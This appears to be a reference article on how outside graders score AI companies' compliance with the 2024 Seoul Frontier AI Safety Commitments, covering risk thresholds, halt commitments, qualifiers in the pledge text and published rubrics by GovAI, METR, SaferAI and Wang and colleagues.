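# Scoring rubrics for the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

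## What the companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises that sixteen AI companies made on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The summit's hosts, the governments of the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea, announced them. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The framework would explain how the company would handle severe risks from its most advanced AI models. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below limits it had set in advance. Four more companies have signed since. The text does not name anyone to check whether the companies keep their promises, and researchers and watchdog groups have written scoring rubrics to do that from outside.

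The Seoul summit was the second in a series of government summits on AI safety, after one at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists the original signatories. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google (including Google DeepMind), IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China.

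The official text is on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page, which the government updated on 7 February 2025 to add organisations. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and two Chinese model developers, MiniMax and 01.ai. They joined shortly before the deadline, the Paris summit, which opened three days after the update. At least one of them, Magic, had already published its policy, in July 2024.

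### The text

The commitments consist of a preamble and eight numbered paragraphs, grouped under three "outcomes". The wording below follows AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a plain-text copy of the official document in an archive of AI governance texts.

In the preamble, the companies promise to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, and to "demonstrate how they have achieved this" by publishing a safety framework on severe risks. The framework therefore has to be both a plan for risks that mostly lie in the future and proof that the company has behaved responsibly, though a plan is poorly suited to prove this. The preamble lets companies change their approach as the science develops, if they say so publicly and give reasons.

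It then lists eight "current best practices" that the signatories also affirm:

- red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its dangerous behaviours, by both staff and outsiders
- working toward information sharing
- cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run)
- incentives for third parties to find and report flaws
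- tools that let users tell whether audio or images come from an AI
- public reports on what models can do, where they fail and what they are suited to
- research on risks to society
- use of frontier AI on the world's greatest challenges

These match, item for item, the eight commitments that the White House had obtained from AI companies starting in July 2023, so a rubric built for the White House pledge is also useful for reading the Seoul one.

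The eight paragraphs hold what was new. Outcome 1 concerns the management of risk and takes up five of them.

- **I.** Companies will assess the risks of their frontier models across the whole life cycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- **II.** They will set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, monitor how close their models come to them, and explain with specific examples how they chose them.
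- **III.** They will describe how they will find and apply mitigations that keep risks within the thresholds, such as changes to a model's behaviour and strong security for unreleased weights.
- **IV.** They will set out explicit processes for a model that meets or exceeds a threshold, and in the extreme will neither develop nor deploy it.
- **V.** They will keep investing in their ability to do all this, and will contribute to best practice and international standards and take account of them.

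Outcome 2 concerns accountability.

- **VI.** Companies will adhere to paragraphs I to V, and to that end will maintain internal governance and assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources.

Outcome 3 concerns transparency.

- **VII.** Companies will be publicly transparent about how they implement paragraphs I to VI, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society; what they withhold from the public they should still share with trusted actors such as their home governments, as appropriate.
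- **VIII.** They will explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their framework and their adherence to it.

A company can satisfy much of paragraphs II, III, IV and VIII by writing something down, because they use verbs like "set out", "articulate" and "explain". Paragraphs I, V and VI require conduct, most of it inside the company, where outsiders see little. Qualifiers also affect what counts as compliance. For example, a company that involves no outsiders can meet paragraph VIII by saying so. Anyone writing a rubric must first break these commitments into items that a grader can check.

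Three definitions follow the main text. One limits the document to frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced in existence, which leaves it unclear what the smaller signatories have committed to do. Another defines a company's "home government" as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Under the last, companies may define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards in place, the context of deployment or other relevant factors, and it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". This last clause is among the most useful in the document for a grader, because it rules out thresholds too vague for anyone to tell when a model has crossed them.

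### Thresholds and the promise to halt

The halt commitment, the closing sentence of paragraph IV, drew most of the attention in May 2024. In it, a company promises to stop if it cannot keep risks below its thresholds. The company sets these thresholds itself under paragraph II. It should do so with "input from trusted actors", including home governments as appropriate, and in line with international agreements that those governments have joined. The commitments don't specify a level, so a company promises more if it sets low thresholds and may never have to stop if it sets high ones.

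To narrow this gap, 27 countries and the European Union agreed on the second day of the summit to work on shared risk thresholds and to develop proposals before the French summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. But that September, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observed in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* that there was no universal standard for an "acceptable" level of risk and that each developer decided for itself.

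The companies' own frameworks also cover the halt commitment unevenly. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compared the twelve frameworks published by then. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight. Six contain both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's contains neither. The companies promised in Seoul "not to develop or deploy", so on METR's reading half of the frameworks omit at least one part of the promise.

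### What a safety framework is

Companies give these documents various names, including "responsible scaling policy", "preparedness framework" and "frontier safety framework". Alaga and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) define them as risk management policies that set out how a company intends to keep the risks of developing and deploying frontier AI at an acceptable level. They find that these policies usually have four components. The company identifies how its models could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance through biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. It explains how it will test for the relevant capabilities. It specifies the safeguards required at each level of capability. Finally, it describes the governance meant to ensure that staff follow the policy.

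The idea was less than a year old when the companies met in Seoul. METR proposed it in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such document that September, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The other thirteen original signatories had not yet produced one when they promised to do so.

Most frameworks center on what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls if-then commitments, under which a company applies a stated response if a model reaches a stated capability. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a threshold called "High" for biological and chemical risks. A model reaches it when it can give a person with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI must then apply suitable security controls while it develops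 the model, and it does not deploy the model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks.

This has had practical effects. In June 2025, as its models approached the biology threshold, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing, work with outside experts and additional security controls. But the wording still leaves the company much discretion, because an internal group of its leaders recommends which safeguards it needs and "sufficiently" has no numerical definition. A grader can confirm that the threshold and the response exist, but has much less evidence for judging whether the response would be enough.

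Companies also revise their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, five of them from 2026. The Seoul preamble permits this, but any score therefore applies to only one version of a framework on one date.

### Why outsiders do the grading

The official text describes the commitments as voluntary. It names no grader, contains no scoring method and sets no penalty for breaking them. Paragraphs VII and VIII, under which the companies report on themselves, come closest to oversight.

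In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that a company can join a voluntary scheme and then implement it partly, not at all, or in ways that nobody can verify, while its signature gives the public the impression that it has acted. They also see advantages, since a voluntary scheme lets companies try different methods and can span countries with different legal systems. They criticize the White House pledge for lacking a mechanism to monitor it or to tell the public what the companies had done. The Seoul text goes further by requiring companies to publish a document with specified contents, though it does not say who should read it.

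Ben Garfinkel, the director of GovAI, said in the UK government's press release that the Seoul commitments would "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety". Four months later, GovAI published the rubric by Alaga and colleagues. They argue that grading exposes weaknesses that companies can then fix, that public grades may start a race to the top among firms that want to look responsible, and that regulators will need to know how to grade frameworks if they ever become law. They also mention "safety washing", in which a company presents its framework as better than it is to a public without the expertise to tell. The hope of a race to the top is the most speculative of these arguments, since it requires companies to care about their grades and to respond by improving their safety practices as well as their written frameworks.

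Whether a company published a framework at all can depend on the grader's judgement. In late 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve of the twenty signatories with a framework and six without: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two were IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung, which had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories as having failed to keep the promise, which treats both documents as falling short, whereas a grader who accepted both would count six.

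Laws now cover some of these commitments. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The European Union's AI Act has a code of practice under which signatories supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit these rules (OpenAI, 2026). In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, all Seoul signatories, made a voluntary pledge at the White House that includes independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). These laws and pledges do not add a grader or a penalty to the Seoul text.

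### The vocabulary of grading

A **rubric** is a written set of items and rules that graders use to turn evidence into scores, as teachers do when they mark essays. It should let two people reading the same document reach similar scores, and let whoever is being scored see why.

A **criterion** is a quality or practice that graders score using the rubric. One of GovAI's seven criteria is credibility, meaning how likely a framework would be to keep risks at an acceptable level if the company followed it. That is too broad to judge directly, so GovAI breaks it into **indicators**, narrower questions that guide the judgement. One indicator of credibility is whether clear causal pathways explain how the framework would keep risks acceptable. GovAI has 21 indicators across its criteria. Wang and colleagues attach their 30 indicators directly to the eight White House commitments, and theirs are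 narrower still. One is whether the company takes steps to protect children.

Rubrics differ in what they call a criterion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the non-profit SaferAI, scores 65 "criteria", many of which are as specific as another rubric's indicators. The number of items in a rubric is therefore a poor measure of how demanding it is.

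A **weight** is the share of the total score that an item or group of items carries. SaferAI sorts its criteria into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on them, for an overall score of 34%. OpenAI scored 32%, 28%, 38% and 35%, for an overall score of 33%. If SaferAI had instead given half the total weight to risk identification and split the rest equally among the other three groups, Anthropic would have scored about 32% and OpenAI about 33%, reversing their order. GovAI's rubric assigns no weights. Alaga and colleagues list this as a limitation because they doubt that their seven criteria matter equally.

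## Splitting the pledge into items that can be checked

A grader cannot give one score to paragraph II of the Seoul commitments, because it contains several promises and a company may keep some and break others. Each item therefore has to be a single question that a grader can answer from evidence. The text leaves many details open, and how a grader settles them can change a company's score even if the company's conduct stays the same.

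### Thresholds: paragraph II

Paragraph II has five sentences in AGORA's copy of the text. Together with the definition of thresholds that follows the main text, they yield about seven items:

1. The company has set thresholds for severe risks.
2. It is possible to tell whether a model has crossed them.
3. The company checks whether its models have crossed them, and how close they are.
4. Trusted actors, such as the company's home government, gave input.
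5. The thresholds align with relevant international agreements.
6. The company explains how it chose them.
7. It gives specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk.

Some of these items are more binding than others. Companies "will" set thresholds and check them, but the thresholds only "should" have the remaining features. A strict grader could require every item anyway, while a lenient one could treat items 4 to 7 as extra credit.

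The grade for item 1 may depend on how the grader defines a threshold. In December 2025 METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve published frameworks, all but those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. However, the Seoul text also lets companies define thresholds by estimates of risk, by safeguards or by the context of deployment. METR did find a condition for halting deployment in Naver's framework and one for halting development in Nvidia's, so a grader who follows the Seoul definition might pass both companies.

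Item 2 is more demanding. G42's framework lists a biological threshold that a model reaches when its capabilities "could facilitate biological security threats", which people could argue about for almost any capable model. The framework later describes a model that enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, which is much easier to test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4) quantifies part of its threshold for automated research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. A model also reaches it if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons plausibly related to automation, which the grader still has to judge.

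The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter on this point. It requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The Seoul text does not require an unreached tier, so a company could satisfy item 1 by listing only thresholds that its models passed long ago.

The text for item 5 refers to agreements without naming them, so a grader would first have to decide which ones count and might reasonably drop the item.

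### What happens at a threshold: paragraph IV

Paragraph IV splits into three items. First, the company has an explicit process for a model that meets or exceeds a threshold. Second, it continues to develop or deploy the model only if it assesses that the residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) would stay below the threshold. Third, it commits to halt development and deployment if no safeguards can keep the risk below the threshold.

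The rule on residual risk is less well known than the halt commitment but probably matters more from day to day, because it applies to any model whose safeguards are not ready yet. Its weakness is the phrase "only if they assess", which leaves the assessment to the company. An outsider can check that an assessment exists and perhaps read it, but a company that wrongly concludes that the risk is low has still followed the rule.

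Small changes in the wording of the halt commitment can greatly change what it requires. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, turned the Seoul pledge into a list of contents for safety frameworks. Its *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* includes a commitment to pause "development or deployment to the public" if risks remain too high. In Seoul, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy", which rules out both. The Forum's version requires a pause in only one of the two, and it covers only deployment to the public. A company that cancelled a release but kept training the model and using it internally would satisfy the Forum's version but break the Seoul pledge.

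Anthropic's policy shows how an item's wording can determine whether a score changes. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company had committed to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. A footnote in the policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if competitors were not meeting similar standards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. Under version 3.4, it promises to delay only in scenarios that depend on competitors. In one scenario, Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In other cases it "would strongly consider" pausing.

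If the item is "the framework contains a commitment to halt", the old policy passes, as it did in METR's count, and the new one probably fails. If the item is "the framework contains an *unconditional* commitment to halt", both versions fail and the score does not change, although Williams and Freund consider this update the most significant the policy has had.

The preamble also allows companies to change their approaches to meeting the outcomes if they explain the changes publicly. Anthropic explained its change by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, so it would pass an item on explaining changes. But it is a stretch to read the preamble as permission to drop something that paragraph IV specifically requires.

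Other companies raise the same problem. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, found that even the leaders in safety practice were retreating from earlier commitments. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated commitments to pause. Seven months earlier, METR had counted all four among the six companies whose frameworks covered both halves of the promise.

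### Safeguards and outsiders: paragraphs III and VIII

Paragraph III mostly commits companies to describing their safeguards. METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve frameworks and security measures for model weights in all but Naver's. An item that every framework passes can still show if a company later drops the practice, but it doesn't separate good frameworks from bad ones.

The three activities in paragraph VIII (assessing risks, judging the framework and checking adherence) need separate items, because a company can invite outsiders to do one and not the others. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) separates reviews of adherence from reviews of adequacy, and notes that Anthropic and G42 had committed to commission reviews of adherence. Anthropic's current policy provides for a third-party review about once a year that covers its main procedural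 commitments but not "substantive outcomes". The policy requires outside review of risk reports only in narrower circumstances, for example when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version is heavily redacted.

In its version of paragraph VIII, the Frontier Model Forum asks how outsiders helped to *develop* the framework, "if applicable", a fourth activity that the Seoul paragraph does not mention. The Forum also recommends that frameworks specify external oversight "as appropriate", which is closer to the Seoul text.

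### Three kinds of item

The items fall into three kinds, based on what a grader must do to answer them. **Document items** concern what a company has written, **conduct items** concern what it has done, and **adequacy items** concern whether what it has written or done is good enough.

Thresholds for biological weapons illustrate all three kinds of item. The document item is whether the framework contains such a threshold, which anyone can check by reading it. The conduct item is whether the company tested its latest model against the threshold before release. The grader needs a published evaluation to answer this, and must either trust it or find someone independent who took part. The adequacy item is whether the threshold is set at the right level.

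To see how hard the last question is, consider the thresholds that METR quotes from four frameworks:

- **OpenAI** ("High"): as described earlier, "meaningful" help for novices with known threats, compared with the tools of 2021.
- **Google DeepMind**: the model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.
- **Microsoft** ("High"): the model gives "meaningful uplift" to a medium-skilled person working on a known threat, or to an expert working on a novel one.
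- **Amazon**: the model may be able to guide malicious actors in developing weapons.

All four pass the document item, but it is unclear which threshold is the most cautious. Amazon's may be if "guide" includes modest help, but it may be the least cautious if "guide" means leading someone through the whole process. OpenAI and Google DeepMind use different baselines, and nobody has defined how much help is "meaningful". Two biosecurity experts could rank the four differently, and neither ranking would show whether any threshold is low enough, because that also depends on how much risk society should accept.

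Scores can differ widely depending on whether most items check for presence or quality. METR's list records whether elements are present, and three of its nine elements appear in all twelve frameworks. Stelling and colleagues, who also judge the quality of the contents, found a median score of about 18% for twelve frameworks. They calculate that a company combining the best practices of all its peers would reach 54%. The two results are compatible because a framework can include every expected heading but have little substance under them.

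Document items are the easiest to score, but there is still disagreement over some, such as whether IBM and Samsung have published a framework. Conduct items vary more in how easy they are to check. Anthropic's policy promises a risk report every three to six months, which anyone can check. It also promises to share the final, unredacted report with at least 200 employees, but outsiders can't confirm this unless an insider tells them.

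Adequacy items are the most open to disagreement. Alaga and colleagues, whose three categories roughly follow the three Seoul outcomes, include indicators such as whether a framework has "adequate safety margins". They accept that many of their criteria are difficult to measure objectively and that scores may be inconsistent as a result. Omitting such items would make a rubric more reliable, but it would exclude most of what people want to know. It would also fit the pledge poorly, since Outcome 1 is that companies "effectively" identify, assess and manage risks.

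### What qualifiers do to an item

Many of the promises come with a qualifier, and a grader has to decide what to do with each one.

"As appropriate" occurs four times in the numbered paragraphs. In Paragraph I, for example, companies promise to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. A grader who ignores the qualifier will fail every company that does not test during training, which is stricter than the pledge, but one who gives it full weight cannot fail any of these companies, because each can say that testing was not appropriate.

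A better option is to ask the company to say when it considers testing appropriate, then hold it to that answer. For instance, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that firms could assess risks each time a model's relevant capabilities grow by a factor of two, four or six. Input from home governments, in paragraph II, can be handled in the same way, with the item becoming "the company names the trusted actors it consulted, or explains why it consulted none". The text does not require this explanation, but without it almost nothing in the promise can be checked.

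The halt commitment begins with "In the extreme". The phrase may merely describe the situation in the rest of the sentence, where mitigations cannot keep the risk below the thresholds. It may instead add a further condition, so that a company could cross a threshold without adequate mitigations and still say that the case was not extreme enough. The first reading is more plausible because the sentence already gives the condition for halting, and the sentence before it forbids going ahead when residual risk is above the threshold. A rubric should specify which reading it uses, since a company could easily prefer the second.

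The phrase "how, if at all" changes the pledge the most, because it turns paragraph VIII from a promise to involve outsiders into a promise to report whether they are involved. A company can keep that promise by reporting that none are. A rubric that awards the point only for actual involvement is therefore scoring something the companies did not promise. That can be sensible, but the rubric should then label the point as a measure of good practice rather than compliance.

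The phrase "unless adequately mitigated" in paragraph II means that what otherwise looks like a document item also requires a judgement about adequacy, because a threshold has no practical effect on a company that considers its mitigations adequate.

Companies add their own qualifiers to their frameworks. xAI's framework, for example, outlines thresholds, metrics and procedures that the company "may utilize". Stelling and colleagues mark down such hedging and observe that it is hard to determine whether a company has kept a vague commitment.

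One way to treat qualifiers systematically is to rank provisions by how much freedom they leave. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) use a scale from affordance theory, which studies what objects let people do. From weakest to strongest, a document may allow, encourage, request or demand an action. They applied the scale to the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework and concluded that it requests evaluations in three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) but demands none. Their argument relies largely on the powers of the chief executive or a delegate, who appoints the internal safety group, controls the resources, can reject the group's recommendations and can decide without it. A board committee oversees these decisions, but the chief executive co-led that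 committee at the time.

The scale is flawed as a grading tool because its top level, "demand", cannot distinguish a strict company from a lax one. Coggins and colleagues reserve "demand" for something that nobody can work around, and they point out that the framework is materially only a PDF file. By that standard, no voluntary policy could demand anything. Some of their classifications are also debatable. They say the framework "encourages" the deployment of models with "Medium" capabilities, based on OpenAI's decision to remove the labels "low" and "medium" because they had played no operational role. "Allows" seems a fairer description.

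The lower levels still help in reading the Seoul text. The promise to set thresholds is a request in this sense, while consulting home governments "as appropriate" is little more than permitted.

### A check on the first day

Zach Stein-Perlman's *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* (2024), posted on 21 May within hours of the commitments' release, goes through the eight paragraphs and notes which companies were already complying. Stein-Perlman, a writer who follows AI companies' safety practices, described his comments as off the top of his head and based on public information, and he invited corrections. He used no scoring rule, but his comments are instructive because he ran into most of the difficulties that later graders had to solve.

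He implicitly split paragraph I into three questions: whether companies assessed dangerous capabilities, whether they had committed to doing so regularly, and whether they shared models with outside evaluators before release. Google and Anthropic did well on the first question. OpenAI probably did too, but had not published the details, and Meta's assessments were too narrow. No company did well on the third. Google had given the UK's AI Safety Institute access to Gemini, but only to a version with safety training and filters, which makes it hard to find out what the model could do without them.

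On paragraphs II to IV, he found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had done anything. All three had high-level thresholds, but only Anthropic had largely tied its next threshold to specific tests. They also differed in what they would do on reaching a threshold. Anthropic committed to apply safeguards specified in advance or pause until they were in place. OpenAI would reduce the risk by unspecified means, with a pause as a "last resort", and Google would make a plan. All three would get the same mark on a yes-or-no item about whether the company has a process.

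Stein-Perlman declined to judge paragraphs V and VI, calling them "Too meta to evaluate". This is understandable, because V is about investing in the ability to keep the earlier promises and VI is about adhering to them. An item for "adheres to I to V" would also penalise a company twice for each failure. But parts of both paragraphs can be checked. Companies commit in V to processes for monitoring whether mitigations remain adequate, and in VI to assigning roles and responsibilities, and a framework can be checked for both. Outsiders would find it much harder to establish whether a company assigns "sufficient resources", because they would need its budgets and staff numbers and a view on what is sufficient.

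He thought it odd to assess paragraph VII from public sources, since part of it concerns what companies share privately. He did find one clear failure. OpenAI had just released GPT-4o and announced that it had evaluated the model under its framework and found no more than "Medium" risk, but it had not published the evaluations or the high-level scorecard it had committed to publish. Outsiders could see that these were missing, but they had no comparable way to check whether the evaluations were sound.

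Stein-Perlman observed that paragraph VIII commits companies "to explain whether something is happening rather than do the thing", and he assessed separately whether they had explained the role of outsiders and whether they had involved them. He found that no company had explicitly explained that role, though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had done at least a little to involve outsiders.

His main reservation was that the exercise does not capture where the thresholds lie or whether the mitigations suffice, which he called "absolutely crucial" but hard to evaluate or to set commitments about. He also regretted that the pledge does not mention internal deployment, where a company uses its own models for AI development. A rubric that follows the Seoul wording closely will also omit internal deployment.

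### The practices in the preamble

The companies also affirmed the eight best practices in the preamble, which include red-teaming, security for model weights and the labelling of AI-generated audio and images. No rubric for the Seoul pledge or for safety frameworks appears to score the whole list. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that graded the signatories after the deadline, described the pledge as a promise to implement "red line" risk evaluation policies. Its announcement does not mention labelling or the other practices as things to be graded. Alaga and colleagues include an indicator for stress-testing the framework itself, but none for labelling. Weight security gets more attention because paragraph III repeats it.

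Public descriptions of the pledge can have the opposite emphasis. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, summarises it in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) as a pledge to conduct red-team testing and secure model weights, and only then mentions the frameworks. Someone who knows the pledge from that summary could easily assume that a company's grade covers its red-teaming.

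One reason to leave the list out is that several of its practices are almost impossible to fail, such as working "toward" information sharing or helping to address the world's greatest challenges. Another is that the frameworks were what was new in Seoul, and they had a deadline. But leaving the list out would drop labelling, a conduct item that is one of the few promises in the document an outsider can test directly. The test needs no cooperation from the company, since anyone can generate an image with its product and check whether a user can tell where the image came from. A grader who wants to include the list can adapt the indicators that Wang and colleagues wrote for the White House pledge.

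### An illustrative breakdown

*This reference's own illustration, not a published rubric. It covers selected clauses.*

| Clause | Possible item | Kind | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Users can tell that the company's AI-generated images and audio come from an AI | Conduct | Samples from its products |
| I | The company assessed its latest frontier model before deploying it | Conduct | Dated evaluation report; confirmation from an outside evaluator |
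| I | It states when it will assess models before and during training | Document | Framework |
| II | It sets a threshold for each severe risk it identifies | Document | Framework |
| II | Independent readers could agree on whether a model has crossed the threshold | Adequacy | Framework, test results and several readers |
| II | Trusted actors gave input on the thresholds | Conduct | Names in the framework; confirmation from those consulted |
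| II | It explains how it chose the thresholds | Document | Framework |
| II | It gives specific examples of intolerable situations | Document | Framework |
| III | It describes safeguards for each threshold, including weight security | Document | Framework |
| III | The safeguards would keep the risk below the threshold | Adequacy | Results of attacks on the safeguards; expert review |
| IV | It has an explicit process for a model that reaches a threshold | Document | Framework |
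| IV | It went ahead with a model only after assessing that residual risk was below the threshold | Conduct | Risk assessment dated before the decision |
| IV | It promises to halt both development and deployment if mitigations cannot keep risk below the thresholds | Document | Framework, including footnotes and exceptions |
| V | It has a process for monitoring whether mitigations remain adequate | Document | Framework |
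| VI | It names who is responsible for carrying out the framework | Document | Framework or governance policy |
| VI | Those people have sufficient resources | Adequacy | Budgets, staff numbers and interviews |
| VII | It published the results of its risk assessment for its latest model | Conduct | The publication, with any redactions explained |
| VIII | It states whether outsiders help to assess its risks, its framework and its adherence | Document | Framework; "none do" is enough to pass |

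## Yes-or-no indicators: the rubric for the White House commitments

The rubrics for the Seoul commitments leave out most of the eight best practices in the preamble, but Wang and colleagues have scored companies on the matching White House commitments. They documented their rubric unusually well, publishing the wording behind each indicator, the criterion for passing it, and every score with a reason, so readers can trace how a decision about wording changed a company's result. Ten of the 16 companies they scored also signed the Seoul commitments.

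### A forerunner in 2023

Researchers had already scored AI companies against a government's list before the Bletchley summit. On 27 October 2023 the UK government published 42 recommended practices for frontier AI safety, and at its request six companies released statements of their safety policies the same day. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, compared the statements with the recommended practices. Fifteen researchers took part in the review, which a Cambridge research centre published. They gave a company 2 points if it met a practice, 1 if it "maybe" met it and 0 if it did not. Anthropic came first with 82% and Meta last with 48%.

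The middle score, "maybe", could mean that a company follows part of a practice or that the grader can't tell whether it does. The scores also depended on how the companies understood the government's request. Anthropic lost points mainly on data controls and audits, apparently because it thought the government was asking only about user data. All six companies met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues took as a sign that the practice's wording might be too vague.

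### From eight commitments to 30 indicators

Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Each commitment has a headline and a paragraph of explanation, but no test of whether a company has done enough. Wang and colleagues therefore turned excerpts from the text into indicators, one per excerpt. Each commitment has between two indicators (third-party reporting of flaws) and seven (public reporting). Each of the 16 companies gets a 1 or a 0 on each of the 30 indicators, for a total of 480 scores.

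The seventh commitment illustrates the method. Its headline promises research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy. The explanation, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commits companies "generally" to empower their trust and safety teams, to advance safety research and privacy, to protect children, and to manage AI's risks proactively. Wang and colleagues left out the last of these, which is probably too general to score, and made an indicator of each of the others:

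- **Empower trust and safety teams.** The company names such a team and documents that it has the resources or authority to deal with risks. Two companies passed, Google and Inflection.
- **Advance AI safety research.** The company produces safety research, or tools for safeguards and safety evaluations. Twelve passed.
- **Advance privacy.** The company reduces privacy risks from what its models generate or from the user data it stores. Ten passed.
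- **Protect children.** The company takes steps against child sexual abuse material, for example with a child-protection organisation. Eleven passed.

The criteria affect the scores as much as the choice of excerpts does. Adobe had published research on fairness in AI, but the graders gave it no point for research because they did not count fairness as AI safety. Yet the headline of this commitment specifically mentions research on avoiding bias and discrimination. OpenAI did get the point, for its *Preparedness Framework*, which is a policy rather than research. OpenAI failed the indicator on trust and safety teams because it had described a safety and security committee instead.

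Wang and colleagues accept that all four indicators are very broad. They awarded a point for a constructive step even when the company also did something that worked against the goal. Meta received the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-protection organisations, although the end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Cases like this led them to question whether such high-level commitments mean much.

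Splitting a promise into separate indicators can also make the scoring stricter than the promise itself. In the fourth commitment, companies promise to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses, or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs. Either is enough to keep the promise, but the rubric has a separate indicator for each. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta each passed one and scored 50%. If the graders had accepted either as enough, the average for this commitment would have been 50% instead of 34%.

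### Why only yes or no

Wang and colleagues give three reasons for using binary indicators. They wanted to break the commitments into distinct pieces that a grader could judge on the evidence. They expected narrower criteria to make the initial scores less subjective. Finally, a grader with only two options can concentrate on what separates them.

They admit that binary scores are "potentially reductive" because they discard information that a more complex scale would keep. For example, to pass the indicator on red-teaming coverage, a company has to cover every risk area that the White House listed, including weapons, cyberattacks, tool use, self-replication and societal risks such as bias. Google had tested Gemini for a broad range of risks, but its report did not cover tool use, so it got 0, the same score as Adobe, for which the graders found no relevant evidence.

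Binary scores still require judgement. Amazon and Meta failed this indicator because the graders found no evidence of tests for self-replication or tool use. Anthropic passed, but the published reason for its point mentions only national security, weapons, and trust and safety. The graders may have had further evidence that they left out of that reason.

Wang and colleagues answer the general objection to binary indicators by saying that many small ones can add up to a more detailed scale, and that anyone can use their published data to build a different scale. This is true of how the 30 scores are combined, but it doesn't help with a single indicator that requires several things at once, unless someone goes back to the sources and scores each part separately.

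### Finding evidence and settling disagreements

Wang and colleagues first collected each company's main documents, such as blog posts, technical reports, safety frameworks and model cards (short documents that describe a model and its intended uses). Then, for each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, they used a script to ask Perplexity, an AI search engine, what the company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit the indicator, and to request links. The researchers read the linked pages themselves and used the script only to supplement their own search. Finally, they compiled the sources for each pair and scored it.

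They counted only what companies had deliberately disclosed by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. Their tables do, however, cite a few outside pages, such as a US government list of safety consortium members. They argue that this rule makes comparisons fairer, because each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. A score of 0 therefore means that they did not find sufficient documentation, not that the company broke its promise.

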